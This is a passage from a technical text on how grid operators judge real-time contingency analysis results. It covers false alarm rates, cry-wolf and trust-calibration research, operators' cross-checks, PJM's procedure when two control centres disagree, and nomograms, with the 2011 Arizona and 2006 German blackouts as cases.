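| 420 MVA | 10 minutes | Wait, because the plan is fast enough |
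| 440 MVA | 20 minutes | Act before line A trips |
| 470 MVA | 35 minutes | Act before line A trips, because the load exceeds the short-time rating |

An increase of 20 MVA turns the nuisance into a warning that needs action, but the display still shows the same two lines. Imperial Irrigation District's recurring transformer warning changed similarly in 2011. A filter that hides them because the operator has a plan would also hide them on dangerous afternoons, unless it checks whether the plan can handle the predicted load.

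A violation that is a nuisance to the operator may still matter to the utility's planners. If it appears on sixty afternoons a year, it could justify a higher-capacity line or an automatic scheme, and an operator who deletes the warning from the list removes the evidence for either.

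## False alarm rates and the cry-wolf effect

When real violations are rare, a contingency program can be right about nearly every contingency it simulates and still produce a list in which nearly every reported violation is false. People who receive many false warnings tend to answer later ones more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence for it comes from studies of students responding to alarms that soon turn out right or wrong, whereas operators seldom learn soon whether a contingency result was right.

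### Why most entries can be false

Signal detection theory, a standard way to describe imperfect detectors, sorts results into four kinds:

| | A limit would really be exceeded | No limit would be exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| RTCA lists a violation | Hit | False alarm |
| RTCA lists nothing | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, *h*, is the share of real violations that the program lists. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless contingencies that it lists anyway. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all simulated contingencies that would really exceed a limit. Operators see only the list, so the figure that matters most to them is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are true. Bayes' rule gives it from the other three:

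PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Take an invented control room that tests 2,000 contingencies every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The program wrongly lists 0.1% of harmless contingencies. One run in 100 contains a single real violation, and the program catches 95% of these. A day's results are then:

- 2,000 × 288 = 576,000 simulations
- 576,000 × 0.001 = 576 false entries
- 288 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 2.7 true entries

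The positive predictive value (PPV) is 2.7 / 578.7, or 0.47%, so only about one entry in 212 is true. The PPV is this low, even though the program is wrong about only one harmless contingency in 1,000, because only one contingency in 200,000 is harmful. For half the entries to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 210,000.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used the same effect in their experiments. Their simulated alarm caught 80% of faulty products and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. They varied the PPV from 0.1 to 0.9 by changing only the share of faulty products, from roughly 5% to 82%. The hypothetical RTCA program is a far better detector than that alarm, yet its PPV is about a twentieth of the lowest they tested.

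False alarms outnumber real detections just as heavily in other fields. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculates that a test with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 13,900 false alarms a year. With one attack a year, the test would find about 3.7 infected donations.

The invented base rate may be much too low for some grids. In the simulations of PJM's grid described earlier, about 48 of 8,600 contingencies in each case produced more than a minimal violation. If all 48 were real, a program with the same hit and false alarm rates would list about 46 true violations and nine false ones, a PPV of 84%. Even with a PPV that high, most entries may not be useful, because many of the 46 true violations could be nuisances that call for no action.

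### What grouping repeats changes

The 576 false entries average two per run. They could be 576 separate errors, or two errors that stay on the display all day. Real violations also last for more than one run. If the software counts each problem once, however long it lasts, the PPV depends on how long each kind persists:

| A false entry lasts | A real violation lasts | False problems a day | True problems listed a day | PPV |
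|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | One run | 576 | 2.7 | 0.47% |
| Two hours | One hour | 24 | 0.23 | 0.94% |
| All day | One hour | 2 | 0.23 | 10% |
| All day | One run | 2 | 2.7 | 58% |

Grouping raises the PPV only if false entries last longer than real ones. This is plausible when the cause is a wrong rating that nobody corrects for weeks, but less so when a noisy measurement pushes a line over its limit for one run at a time. If each false entry lasted one run and each real violation lasted an hour, grouping would lower the PPV to about one in 2,500.

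The same reasoning applies to rows within a run. If a wrong rating and a real overload each produce 30 rows, grouping the rows by line makes the list much shorter but leaves the PPV unchanged.

A shorter list still saves operators a lot of work. At two minutes per check, they would need about 19 hours a day to check 576 entries, so they would have to leave many unchecked. Checking two persistent errors would take four minutes.

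### Compliance and reliance

False alarms and misses should affect operators differently. Researchers follow Joachim Meyer in distinguishing compliance (acting on a warning) from reliance (taking no precautions when there is no warning). An operator who moves generation to clear a violation listed by contingency analysis is complying, and one who leaves the grid alone because the analysis lists no violations is relying.

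Compliance should depend on the PPV, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of unlisted contingencies that are harmless. The hypothetical program misses one real violation a week, so only about one in four million of its unlisted results is wrong. On these figures, an operator should doubt any single listed violation but be very confident that an unlisted contingency is harmless. Saying only that the operator trusts or distrusts RTCA would miss this difference.

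Both terms describe behaviour. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, points out that neither implies a particular psychological cause such as trust. Low compliance, like disuse, is therefore weak evidence of disbelief.

### What the laboratory experiments found

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) reports an early series of experiments that used the threat of an electric shock. Participants received three successive warnings, A, B and C, and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A began, and after finding this, Breznitz restricted the time for deciding. The series covered fear and protective action, and varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat. Unlike the shock, which threatened the person warned, an overloaded line threatens equipment and customers many miles from the operator.

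Later researchers used tasks closer to an operator's work. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students a demanding main task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered nearly all or nearly none. The published version, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, describes alarms that combined coloured lights with sounds from civilian cockpits. More urgent alarms changed the response rates only modestly.

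Probability matching, or answering alarms at the same rate as they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, an operator who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). With a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.47%, an operator who used probability matching would act on one entry in 212, chosen at random, and would miss nearly every real violation.

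Ignoring every entry would maximize the number of correct decisions, but it would be sensible only if both kinds of error were about equally harmful. At that PPV, acting on every entry is worthwhile if ignoring a real violation does more than about 210 times the harm of an unnecessary action. The harm from ignoring a violation also depends on how likely the contingency is, which was not a factor in any of these experiments.

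Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal paper, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One group had no alarm. The other three had these:

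| Alarm | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Mean response time to true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 0.37 s |

Students without an alarm took 0.91 seconds to respond to a failure, so the alarm prone to false alarms made students slower than having no alarm. Students with that alarm still responded to 93% of its true alarms. Dixon and colleagues think these students took longer because they were checking the gauge first. The students also wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms, so checking did not always give them the right answer.

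False alarms reduced reliance too. The alarm that gave them never missed a failure, so the students using it could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even before any alarm sounded, they tracked worse than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance. The groups had only about eight students each, and another experiment found a different pattern. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, gave student pilots traffic alerts with varying thresholds. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied less but flew better, presumably because they gave less attention to the alerts.

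### Being able to check an alarm

The four experiments by Manzey and colleagues are more useful for control rooms, because in three of them participants could check an alarm before deciding. The 256 students inspected the output of a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. Behaviour when only 10% of alarms were true changed sharply with the conditions:

| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
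|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | One | Answered about 16% of alarms in the second half |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Checked most alarms |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Checked most alarms |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignored most alarms |

In the first experiment, 35 students worked with alarms of which at most half were true. Sixteen ignored at least 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. In the second experiment, no student ignored that many when 10% or 30% of alarms were true. When 10% were true, students checked so thoroughly that they made the right decision on 98% of alarms. They did worse when 90% were true and often skipped the check.

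Checking alarms took time from the students' other task. Students whose alarms had a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are real) of 0.5 or less completed about 61 items in the second experiment, compared with 75 in the first. Adding another task affected how often students checked, but nearly doubling the time per check made little difference. In the fourth experiment, three of the 12 students with the least reliable alarm ignored more than 90% of its warnings. At a PPV of 0.3, however, students still checked most alarms.

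False alarms therefore do not always cause a cry-wolf effect. The effect was strong when people could not check the alarms, almost disappeared when they could, and partly returned when they were busy. The students' checks always gave the correct answer, which an operator's check of an RTCA result may not.

Recent driving studies also give mixed results. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (2023), drivers who had received at least one false alarm moved over more slowly for a later emergency vehicle than drivers who had received only true alarms. A second false alarm made no further difference. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) tested warnings that included both misses and false alarms, and participants ignored them at both reliability levels. Neither result fits a simple rule that people respond in proportion to the PPV. The 2026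 paper also cites simulator studies that found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

The best-known evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US control centres. The alerts warn that two aircraft may come too close together. The researchers used the tracks to judge whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course and how quickly.

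Of these alerts, 47% were false, which corresponds to a PPV of 53%. The 47% is a share of alerts, not the false alarm rate *f*. Centres with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more cases of aircraft coming too close. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared, because they had already seen the conflict developing.

That last finding probably explains much of the result. Controllers who watch the traffic on radar do not depend on the alert to find a conflict, and can check it at a glance when it comes. Their position resembles the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, at a PPV where even the students who could not check the alarms answered many of them. The comparison also covers only five centres, which may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts.

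Other measurements show a higher share of unneeded alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route air traffic control centres were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they could have counted any alerts that controllers ignored out of distrust as nuisances. This makes the method unsuited to detecting a cry-wolf effect.

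An air traffic conflict alert system in West Africa had a PPV close to that of the invented RTCA list. Experts reviewed 315 alerts from 11 months of operation and classified 313 as false, leaving 0.6% true, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The full paper, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), warns that frequent false alerts could lead controllers to disregard other alarms that share the same sound. But these controllers received about one conflict alert a day, which they would have time to check even if it were almost always false, while the invented control room receives 576 false entries a day.

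The US result therefore shows that skilled people can tolerate a PPV of about 50% when they have a good independent view of the danger. It does not establish that they would tolerate a PPV of 0.5%, or that they would do as well without that view.

### Warnings that events almost never test

RTCA operators lack that independent view, because no meter can measure an overload that has not happened. They also lack feedback on whether they responded correctly, which nearly all the experiments provided. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the response was right. Manzey and colleagues sounded a buzzer after each wrong decision in training and then told the students how many alarms were true. An air traffic controller also sees within minutes whether two aircraft have converged.

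An RTCA warning, by contrast, gets a test only when the contingency happens. In the invented control room, suppose each listed contingency happens twice a year, at random times:

| RTCA result | Time on or missing from the list, per year | Expected tests by a real event |
|---|---|---|
| False entries | Two at any moment, all year | 4 a year |
| True entries | 83 hours in total | One in 53 years |
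| Missed violations | 4.4 hours in total | One in 1,000 years |

An operator who works a fifth of the hours would see a false warning exposed about once a year and would probably never see a true one confirmed. Grouping does not change this, because an error that stays on the list all day can be tested by a real trip at any time that day. Real trips are more common in storms and heat, when real violations may also be more common. True entries would therefore probably be tested somewhat more often than the table shows, unless operators act first.

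Experience would not teach operators to rely less on an empty list, either. The students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge closely because they knew the alarm missed failures, but a control room could miss a real violation every week for decades without an event to reveal it.

Operators therefore have to judge RTCA by other evidence, mainly by whether its results conflict with telemetry or with what they know of the grid. The operators Whitely and colleagues interviewed cited such conflicts, including wrong switch positions and missing automatic schemes. These conflicts are good evidence of a defect, but they give a one-sided sample. Suppose five of the ten entries on a display are true and five are false, and the operator can trace three of the false ones to a model error. The operator has then seen three warnings refuted and none confirmed, and could reasonably conclude that the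 list is much worse than it is. An operator at a utility whose errors do not show up in telemetry would see no refutations and might trust an equally poor list.

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) directly tested what happens without feedback. They had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with the help of an automated aid. Half had an aid that was better at the task than they were, with 90% of its warnings true, and half had a worse one, with 70% true. All the students received feedback in training, but only half continued to receive it in the main test.

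Without feedback, students used the better aid too little. They were about as confident in their own judgement as in the aid, which was more accurate. Feedback raised their trust in the aid, their use of it and the accuracy they achieved with it. Students with the worse aid relied on it too much, and feedback did not correct this. The result gives only indirect support to the idea that missing feedback could make operators undervalue a good contingency program, because the students could see the product they were judging and made 200 decisions in a single session. Wiczorek and Meyer note that most alarm studies give feedback after every trial, while many real workplaces give it only in summary, if at all.

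### Where the experiments probably do apply

RTCA entries are also easier for operators to tell apart than laboratory alarms. Manzey and colleagues randomized the order of true and false alarms so that students could not learn which were which. An RTCA entry names a contingency and a piece of equipment, so an operator can learn that one particular entry is always wrong and still take the others seriously. If two false entries stayed on the list for a week and each real violation lasted an hour, about 44% of new entries would be true, even though nearly all entries displayed at any moment would be false. An operator who ignored the familiar entries and investigated the new ones would be using the list well.

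Knowing the cause of a false alarm may keep the distrust from spreading. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, Mackie (2023) advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as before. Mackie adds that warnings for hazards with a high share of false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act in advance. Unlike the public, operators can receive hundreds of warnings a day, so the advice may not hold in a control room where support staff can explain only a few of them.

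Ignoring familiar entries is still risky, because a familiar overload can grow too large for the utility's plan to handle, as happened at Imperial Irrigation District in 2011.

The effect of workload is the finding most likely to carry over to control rooms. Students who could check alarms mostly did so until they had another task. An operator may be able to look into every new entry on a quiet night, but a storm brings more outages, more phone calls and a longer list at once. The cry-wolf effect should therefore be strongest when a real violation is most likely. Utilities could look for this in their display logs by comparing how often operators open violations on busy and quiet shifts, though a lower rate on busy shifts could also mean the operators had no time.

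Operators could get some of the missing feedback by checking RTCA's predictions against planned outages. A control room that switches out ten lines a week would get about 500 comparisons a year. But operators normally take a line out only when they expect no overload to follow, so the comparisons would show how well RTCA predicts moderate flows and leave its predictions of overload almost untested.

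## How operators decide which results to believe

An operator who has found several false overloads on the RTCA display may come to doubt the whole list (general distrust), or may keep acting on most entries and disregard only those that share a known fault (selective reliance). The interviewed operators who could name the missing schemes and wrong switch positions behind their doubts showed selective reliance.

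### Selective reliance and calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust the automation too much may misuse it, and those who trust it too little may not use it.

Trust can also be more or less specific. Functional specificity means trusting some parts of a program more than others, such as RTCA's overload results more than its voltage results. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as conditions change, such as doubting the overload results while the state estimator has a high mismatch.

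Some types of reported violation can be much more reliable than others. In a hypothetical list, RTCA reports 50 overloads, of which 45 are real, and 50 low voltages, of which five are real.

| Operator's response | Real violations acted on | False violations acted on | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Acts on a random half of each kind | 25 | 25 | 50 |
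| Acts only on overloads | 45 | 5 | 90 |
| Acts only on low voltages | 5 | 45 | 10 |

Half the entries are real, so an operator who acts on a random half relies on the program the right amount overall, but does no better than one who ignores it. The selective operators do much better or much worse depending on whether they doubt the right entries, so their selective reliance amounts to calibrated trust only when they do. Even the operator who makes 90 correct decisions misses five real low voltages.

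The operator with 90 correct decisions and the one with 10 could get the same score on a questionnaire about trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make a similar point about AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Measures of trust do not capture this ability. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used novices, who are unlikely to know a tool's weaknesses the way an experienced operator does.

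Lee and See distinguish information about a tool's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers meant it for). Real events seldom test RTCA's predictions, so operators have little information about its performance. Knowing how it works can partly make up for this. An operator who knows that the model assumes unmetered switches are closed can identify doubtful results without waiting for one to turn out wrong.

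### Cues, patterns and mental simulation

Which results operators rely on also depends on how they use them in a decision. The usual account is the recognition-primed model, which Klein (1993) set out in *Decision Making in Action* and which grew from research on firefighters. An experienced person notices cues, recognises a familiar pattern and thinks of one plausible action, rather than listing all the options and choosing the best. The person then imagines carrying out that action and, if it seems likely to fail, tries another.

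Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, adapted the model to control rooms. An operator's cues include alarms, displays and phone calls. The operator might recognize a pattern in them, such as that one more line trip would start a cascade. The operator uses mental simulation first to test this explanation against the cues and later to test a proposed remedy.

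RTCA can supply a cue, but operators also use it to check their own projections. In the Cascadia example, the operator had worked out a loading of about 140% before looking up the program's 134.8%. The two figures were close, so the result was easy to believe.

An unexpected result is harder to judge because the operator has no projection to compare it with and has to work backwards from the listed overload to a plausible cause. Nobody can mentally simulate thousands of contingencies, so RTCA is most useful for the ones the operator has not considered. Operators who use it only to confirm their own projections lose much of that benefit.

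The evidence that operators reason this way is thin. Greitzer and Podmore illustrated their model with a simulated grid restoration scripted by industry experts, not a record of a real shift. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that few citable sources describe how operators use control-room tools.

### Operators and engineers

Anderson and colleagues also contrast operators with the engineers who build and support the tools. Many US operators previously worked on lines or in substations, or ran power equipment on naval vessels. In this account, engineers reason analytically, welcome new tools and base decisions on precise numerical results. Operators reason from physical experience, are sceptical of new technology and rely on past events, written procedures and conversations with other people.

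This contrast is the researchers' summary, not a survey finding about transmission operators. It draws on *Occupational Cultures as a Challenge to Technological Innovation* (von Meier, 2002), which is based on 56 interviews with 71 people at six utilities. Most interviewees worked in local distribution, and the study was about automating distribution networks. Von Meier chose the utilities mainly for convenience and access, found most interviewees through other interviewees, and analysed the answers qualitatively. She also warns that the two cultures do not match job titles exactly.

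She found that engineers tend to expect equipment to work according to the rules even if it has not done so before, while operators expect it to behave as it did in the past, even if analysis suggests otherwise. An RTCA warning about a contingency that has never happened has no past event to support it, only analysis, so it is the kind of evidence that operators in her account find least convincing.

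Von Meier considers both ways of thinking rational. A model may treat two transformers with the same rating as identical, while an operator knows that one runs hotter. Operators also care more about whether a number is basically true than about how precise it is. On this view, knowing that line 3 really is out of service would help them far more than the decimal place in "134.8%".

### The checks operators make

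One of the quickest checks is to add up the flows at a bus. Suppose three lines meet at a bus that has no load or generation. The meters there show 210 MW coming in on one line and 120 MW and 40 MW going out on the others, so 50 MW is missing. If the meter at the far end of the line that shows 40 MW reads 88 MW, the local reading is probably wrong. The operator has to use SCADA readings for this check. The estimator calculates flows, load and generation from a single set of voltages, so its figures balance even when they are wrong.

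Operators can use reactive power readings to detect a false breaker position. Greitzer and Podmore's script includes a breaker that is open but indicates closed, and they list checking whether reactive power from an open-ended line is flowing into the bus. A line connected at only one end carries no real power to the other end, but its capacitance still produces reactive power. Anderson and colleagues give a typical value of 0.19 megavars (MVAr) per kilometre for a 230-kilovolt overhead line, so a 100-kilometre line open at its far end would send about 19 MVAr into the near bus. If both ends were closed and the line carried almost no real power, each bus would receive roughly half of that. If both ends were open, the meters would read zero.

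Operators can also compare a line's telemetry with the state estimator's value. A large gap shows that something is wrong but not which figure to believe. If the meter reading has not changed for hours while nearby flows have, the meter is probably stuck and the estimate may be better. If the two figures agree, operators have more reason to trust the flow that RTCA starts from on that line, but the agreement does not confirm the line's rating or the predicted effect of a contingency.

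Comparing the latest run with the previous one helps operators judge a prediction. Suppose line A carries 300 MW and line B carries 250 MW. RTCA predicts that losing A would raise B to 370 MW, or 88% of its 420 MW limit. Five minutes later, both lines carry the same flows, but RTCA predicts 112%. Either the share of A's flow that would move to B has risen from 40% to about 73%, or B's limit in the model has fallen to about 330 MW. The operator can check whether a switch position or a rating has changed.

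The result may be correct despite such a jump. A third line that was carrying very little power may have opened, which would barely change present flows but would leave one fewer path for A's power if A trips.

When these checks do not show whether a result is right, the operator can call an operations engineer, as most operators do for an unsolved contingency. The engineer knows more about how the program works, while the operator may know more about the equipment, and either can be wrong. At MISO in 2003, the two disagreed about the Stuart–Atlanta line, and the engineer was right.

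Operators can also compare their results with the reliability coordinator's. During the Ohio windstorm of June 2022, according to Anderson and colleagues, the coordinator and the transmission operator stayed in constant contact by phone. They verified equipment ratings and compared their views of how the system was connected before taking any control action. This let them look for the cause of any difference between their results, which they could not have done by comparing only the final percentages.

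### When two control centres disagree

PJM has a written procedure for such differences. Before changing generation to relieve a line, its dispatchers compare their contingency results with those of the utility that owns the line, including the flows before and after the contingency and the ratings. If the results differ, PJM (2026) operates to the more conservative one until staff can explain the difference. For a significant difference, its transmission operations manual sets out these steps:

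1. PJM investigates the model and tries to resolve the problem within an hour. Staff may check distribution factors against a seasonal planning case, or simulate the contingency separately and confirm that the switches are in the right positions.
2. If the difference exceeds 5% and staff expect it to last two hours, dispatchers bring in support staff from both organisations.
3. Once they understand or resolve the difference, both organisations use the more accurate analysis, even if it is less conservative.
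4. Support staff try to correct the models within 24 hours.

The procedure can require dispatchers to act on a result they don't believe. Suppose PJM predicts 1,040 MW on a line with a limit of 1,000 MW, and the utility predicts 970 MW. Dispatchers would relieve the line by 40 MW even if they suspected that PJM's model was wrong. If each megawatt of generation they moved took 0.2 MW off the line, they would have to move 200 MW. Having to move that much generation gives both organisations a reason to find the error quickly.

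Using the more conservative result reduces missed violations but increases false ones. Suppose each centre misses 5% of real violations and wrongly lists 0.1% of harmless contingencies. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25% of real violations, but at least one wrongly lists about 0.2% of harmless contingencies, twice the rate for either alone. Their errors are probably not independent, because the utility supplies much of the data in PJM's model. If four-fifths of each centre's misses came from shared data, both would still miss about 4% of real violations. Agreement between the two centres is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

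Operators may also find it hard to tell which result is more conservative. If one centre predicts an overload on line A and the other on line B, changing generation to relieve A could make B worse. The operators would then have to find a remedy that works in both models or decide which model is wrong.

### Air traffic controllers and their tools

The closest field evidence that selective reliance can work comes from air traffic control. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators and held discussions with 12 controllers, as part of a project to develop AI agents for this work. They found that trust in existing tools had "contours", areas of higher and lower trust that controllers learned from experience and kept revising.

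One controller estimated that at least half of the potential conflicts shown by a tool were never conflicts, and described learning to filter out the false ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time but was careful in situations where it had been misleading before. Controllers also learned from colleagues on their watch (a team that works the same shifts), and different watches used the tools differently.

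Procter and Rouncefield (2026) later described, in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, how air traffic controllers decide when to be careful. Controllers recognise situations where a tool tends to be wrong, draw on their understanding of how it works and compare it with other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone. These habits closely resemble the grid operators' checks.

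Neither paper measured how often controllers dismissed a true warning, so the studies show that controllers rely on tools selectively, but not how accurately they judge which warnings to trust. Grid operators also lack the quick feedback that controllers get, so a mistaken belief that a certain reported overload is false could last for years, and colleagues could pass it on to new staff as easily as a correct one.

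### When experience runs out

Selective reliance is best justified when an operator knows why a result is wrong and can confirm that the reason still applies. For example, an operator who has just checked a switch can soundly dismiss an overload that appears because the model has that switch in the wrong position.

An exception learned from experience holds only in conditions like those in which the operator learned it. For example, an operator may have learned on quiet days that sudden jumps, like the one from 88% to 112% on line B, come from bad switch data. During a storm, a third line may really have opened, and the same habit would lead the operator to dismiss a true warning.

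Greitzer and Podmore explain that unfamiliar conditions are difficult because the cues match no known pattern, so the operator has to reason through the problem, which takes more effort and time. If there is no time to run more studies, operators ask each other for their views, which helps only if one of them has better information.

Storms can cut off telemetry and leave the model with wrong switch positions, so RTCA may be least accurate when operators most need it. A storm alone is therefore not a reason to trust it more. Checks based on physics are more dependable than remembered exceptions, because flows at a bus must balance even on an unusual day. Acting on the more conservative result also protects the grid while staff look for the cause, as long as the remedy does not create another overload.

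Simulator training could give operators some of the experience they don't get on normal shifts. Greitzer and Podmore propose scenarios that include near misses and unusual cases. Instructors could add false RTCA results and surprising true ones, then trip the line to show trainees whether they were right to dismiss the warnings.

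## Offline studies, nomograms and operating guides as substitutes

When real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) is down, or operators doubt its results, they can use material that engineers prepared earlier. This includes studies of the grid for a season or the next day, nomograms (charts or formulas of safe operating conditions), and guides that pair a contingency with a response. All of it assumes that certain lines and generators will be running.

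### How engineers prepare them

A seasonal study starts from a base case, a model of the grid at one moment in the coming season. For 2010–11, utilities in the western United States shared five base cases, covering low and high summer load, low and high winter load, and high spring load. Each utility added accurate detail for its own system but generally left the default data in place for everyone else's. It then simulated contingencies and shared the results with its neighbours.

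A next-day study adds tomorrow's expected outages, load, generation and power transfers. Reliability coordinators combine contingency analysis with studies of voltage and transient stability, according to Anderson and colleagues. The results depend on the forecasts. In 2011, the organisations that balance supply and demand in the West sent their coordinator the next day's approved transfers by 10 a.m., and most did not update them later.

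Whitely and colleagues found that too few staff, inaccurate network models and missing outage information sometimes made next-day studies unreliable, which could lead operators to set the wrong limits. Some utilities start these studies from the previous day's control-room model. If an operator distrusts RTCA because that model has a wrong impedance, a next-day study won't help unless an engineer has corrected the impedance.

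To make a nomogram, engineers choose two or three quantities that operators can read from their displays, such as the flows on two import routes. They fix everything else, raise the flows in steps and simulate the contingencies at each step. The points where a contingency first breaks a limit form the edge of the safe region.

An operating guide might require the operator to start a certain power station if line A trips while line B carries more than 400 MW. Imperial Irrigation District had a similar plan to start generation after losing a transformer.

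### A nomogram with one generator missing

Take an invented city that imports *N* megawatts from the north and *E* megawatts from the east. A local power station supplies another *G* megawatts. Engineers find that two contingencies matter. Losing line A puts the most strain on line X, and losing line B puts the most strain on line Y:

flow on X after losing A = 0.5*N* + 0.25*E* − 0.25*G*

flow on Y after losing B = 0.25*N* + 0.5*E* − 0.25*G*

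Each of the surviving lines has an emergency limit of 500 MW. The engineers assume that the station produces 400 MW, which takes 100 MW off both lines. The printed chart then allows any imports that satisfy both of these conditions:

2*N* + *E* ≤ 2,400

*N* + 2*E* ≤ 2,400

If the station is out of service, both right-hand sides fall to 2,000. The safe region loses 31% of its area, but the printed chart stays the same:

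| Import from the east (MW) | Printed limit on import from the north (MW) | True limit with the station out (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 800 | 800 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0 |

The outage also moves the system closer to its limit, because the city has to import what the station no longer produces. Suppose the city uses 1,400 MW. With the station running, it imports 650 MW from the north and 350 MW from the east, and losing line A would load line X to 62.5% of its limit. With the station out, the imports rise to 900 and 500 MW, and the same loss would load line X to 115%. The chart would still show 50 MW of margin. RTCA would find the overload even if nobody remembered that the station was out, because it starts from measured generation.

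Engineers can print a second chart for days when the station is out. But ten stations that may each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and a line outage changes the fractions in the formulas as well as the totals. A utility could instead use the station-out chart every day. That would be safe here, but the utility would needlessly give up 200 MW of northern imports when the station was running and the city was importing 400 MW from the east.

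### Arizona Public Service, 8 September 2011

Arizona Public Service had no working state estimator or RTCA when the loss of its Hassayampa–North Gila line began the 2011 blackout. Its operators relied on a manual that listed previously studied contingencies and a planned response to each. Staff wrote a new manual every year and usually updated it several times during the year.

APS's manual and seasonal studies had not examined the loss of this line together with that day's generator outages. San Diego and Baja California were generating 4,168 MW, compared with 5,774 MW at the summer peak, partly because plants were out for maintenance. APS said it had trouble getting outage information from other organisations because of market and tariff concerns. It could have asked an engineer or the reliability coordinator to study current conditions, but it usually relied on the manual.

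The manual left APS unprepared for two consequences of losing the line. One was the overloading of Imperial Irrigation District's network. APS's seasonal model included that network, but nobody used the model to study the next day's conditions. The other was that the line might be hard to reconnect. When a heavily loaded line opens, the voltage angles at its two ends can move far apart, and closing it again could damage generators or destabilise the grid.

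The line had tripped several times before, most recently on 7 July 2011, without starting a cascade, so experience would not have warned the operators either. Even the line's official operating limit was invalid on the day of the blackout, because the studies behind it had not properly accounted for the effects of protection systems.

The official investigators concluded that RTCA would have let APS study the loss of the line under the actual conditions. It would have accounted for the generator outages, but APS would also have needed live data from Imperial Irrigation District's lower-voltage network to predict the overloads there. A working RTCA with the usual narrow model could therefore have missed those overloads too.

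APS had been working with a vendor on RTCA before the blackout and sped up the work afterwards. The manual may have made the lack of RTCA seem less urgent, but the investigators did not report why the work had taken so long.

### Northern Germany, 4 November 2006

In 2006, staff at the German grid operator E.ON Netz judged the security of their grid without calculating it. *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the final report by UCTE, an association of grid operators in continental Europe, describes how a request from a shipyard led to a cascade that split the European grid into three. More than 15 million households lost power.

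The shipyard wanted E.ON Netz to switch off the double-circuit 380-kilovolt Conneforde–Diele line at 1 a.m. on 5 November so a cruise ship could pass along the river Ems. E.ON Netz had done this several times before. It analysed the plan with standard planning data and found no breach of N-1 security. The neighbouring operators, RWE and TenneT, also found their grids heavily loaded but secure. As a precaution, the operators cut the import capacity from Germany to the Netherlands for the early hours of 5 November from 2,343 to 1,834 MW.

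On 3 November the shipyard asked to move the switching forward to 10 p.m. on 4 November, and E.ON Netz provisionally agreed. The capacity cut assumed in the original study did not apply at that hour, and under the auction rules it was too late to arrange one.

UCTE gives two accounts of what E.ON Netz did next. According to the chronology, a new analysis found no breach, but according to the chapter on causes, staff made only an empirical estimate of the flows and considered a contingency analysis unnecessary. In both accounts, a calculation at 21:29 the next evening showed present flows within limits, and staff assumed without further calculation that the grid would still be N-1 secure once the line was switched off.

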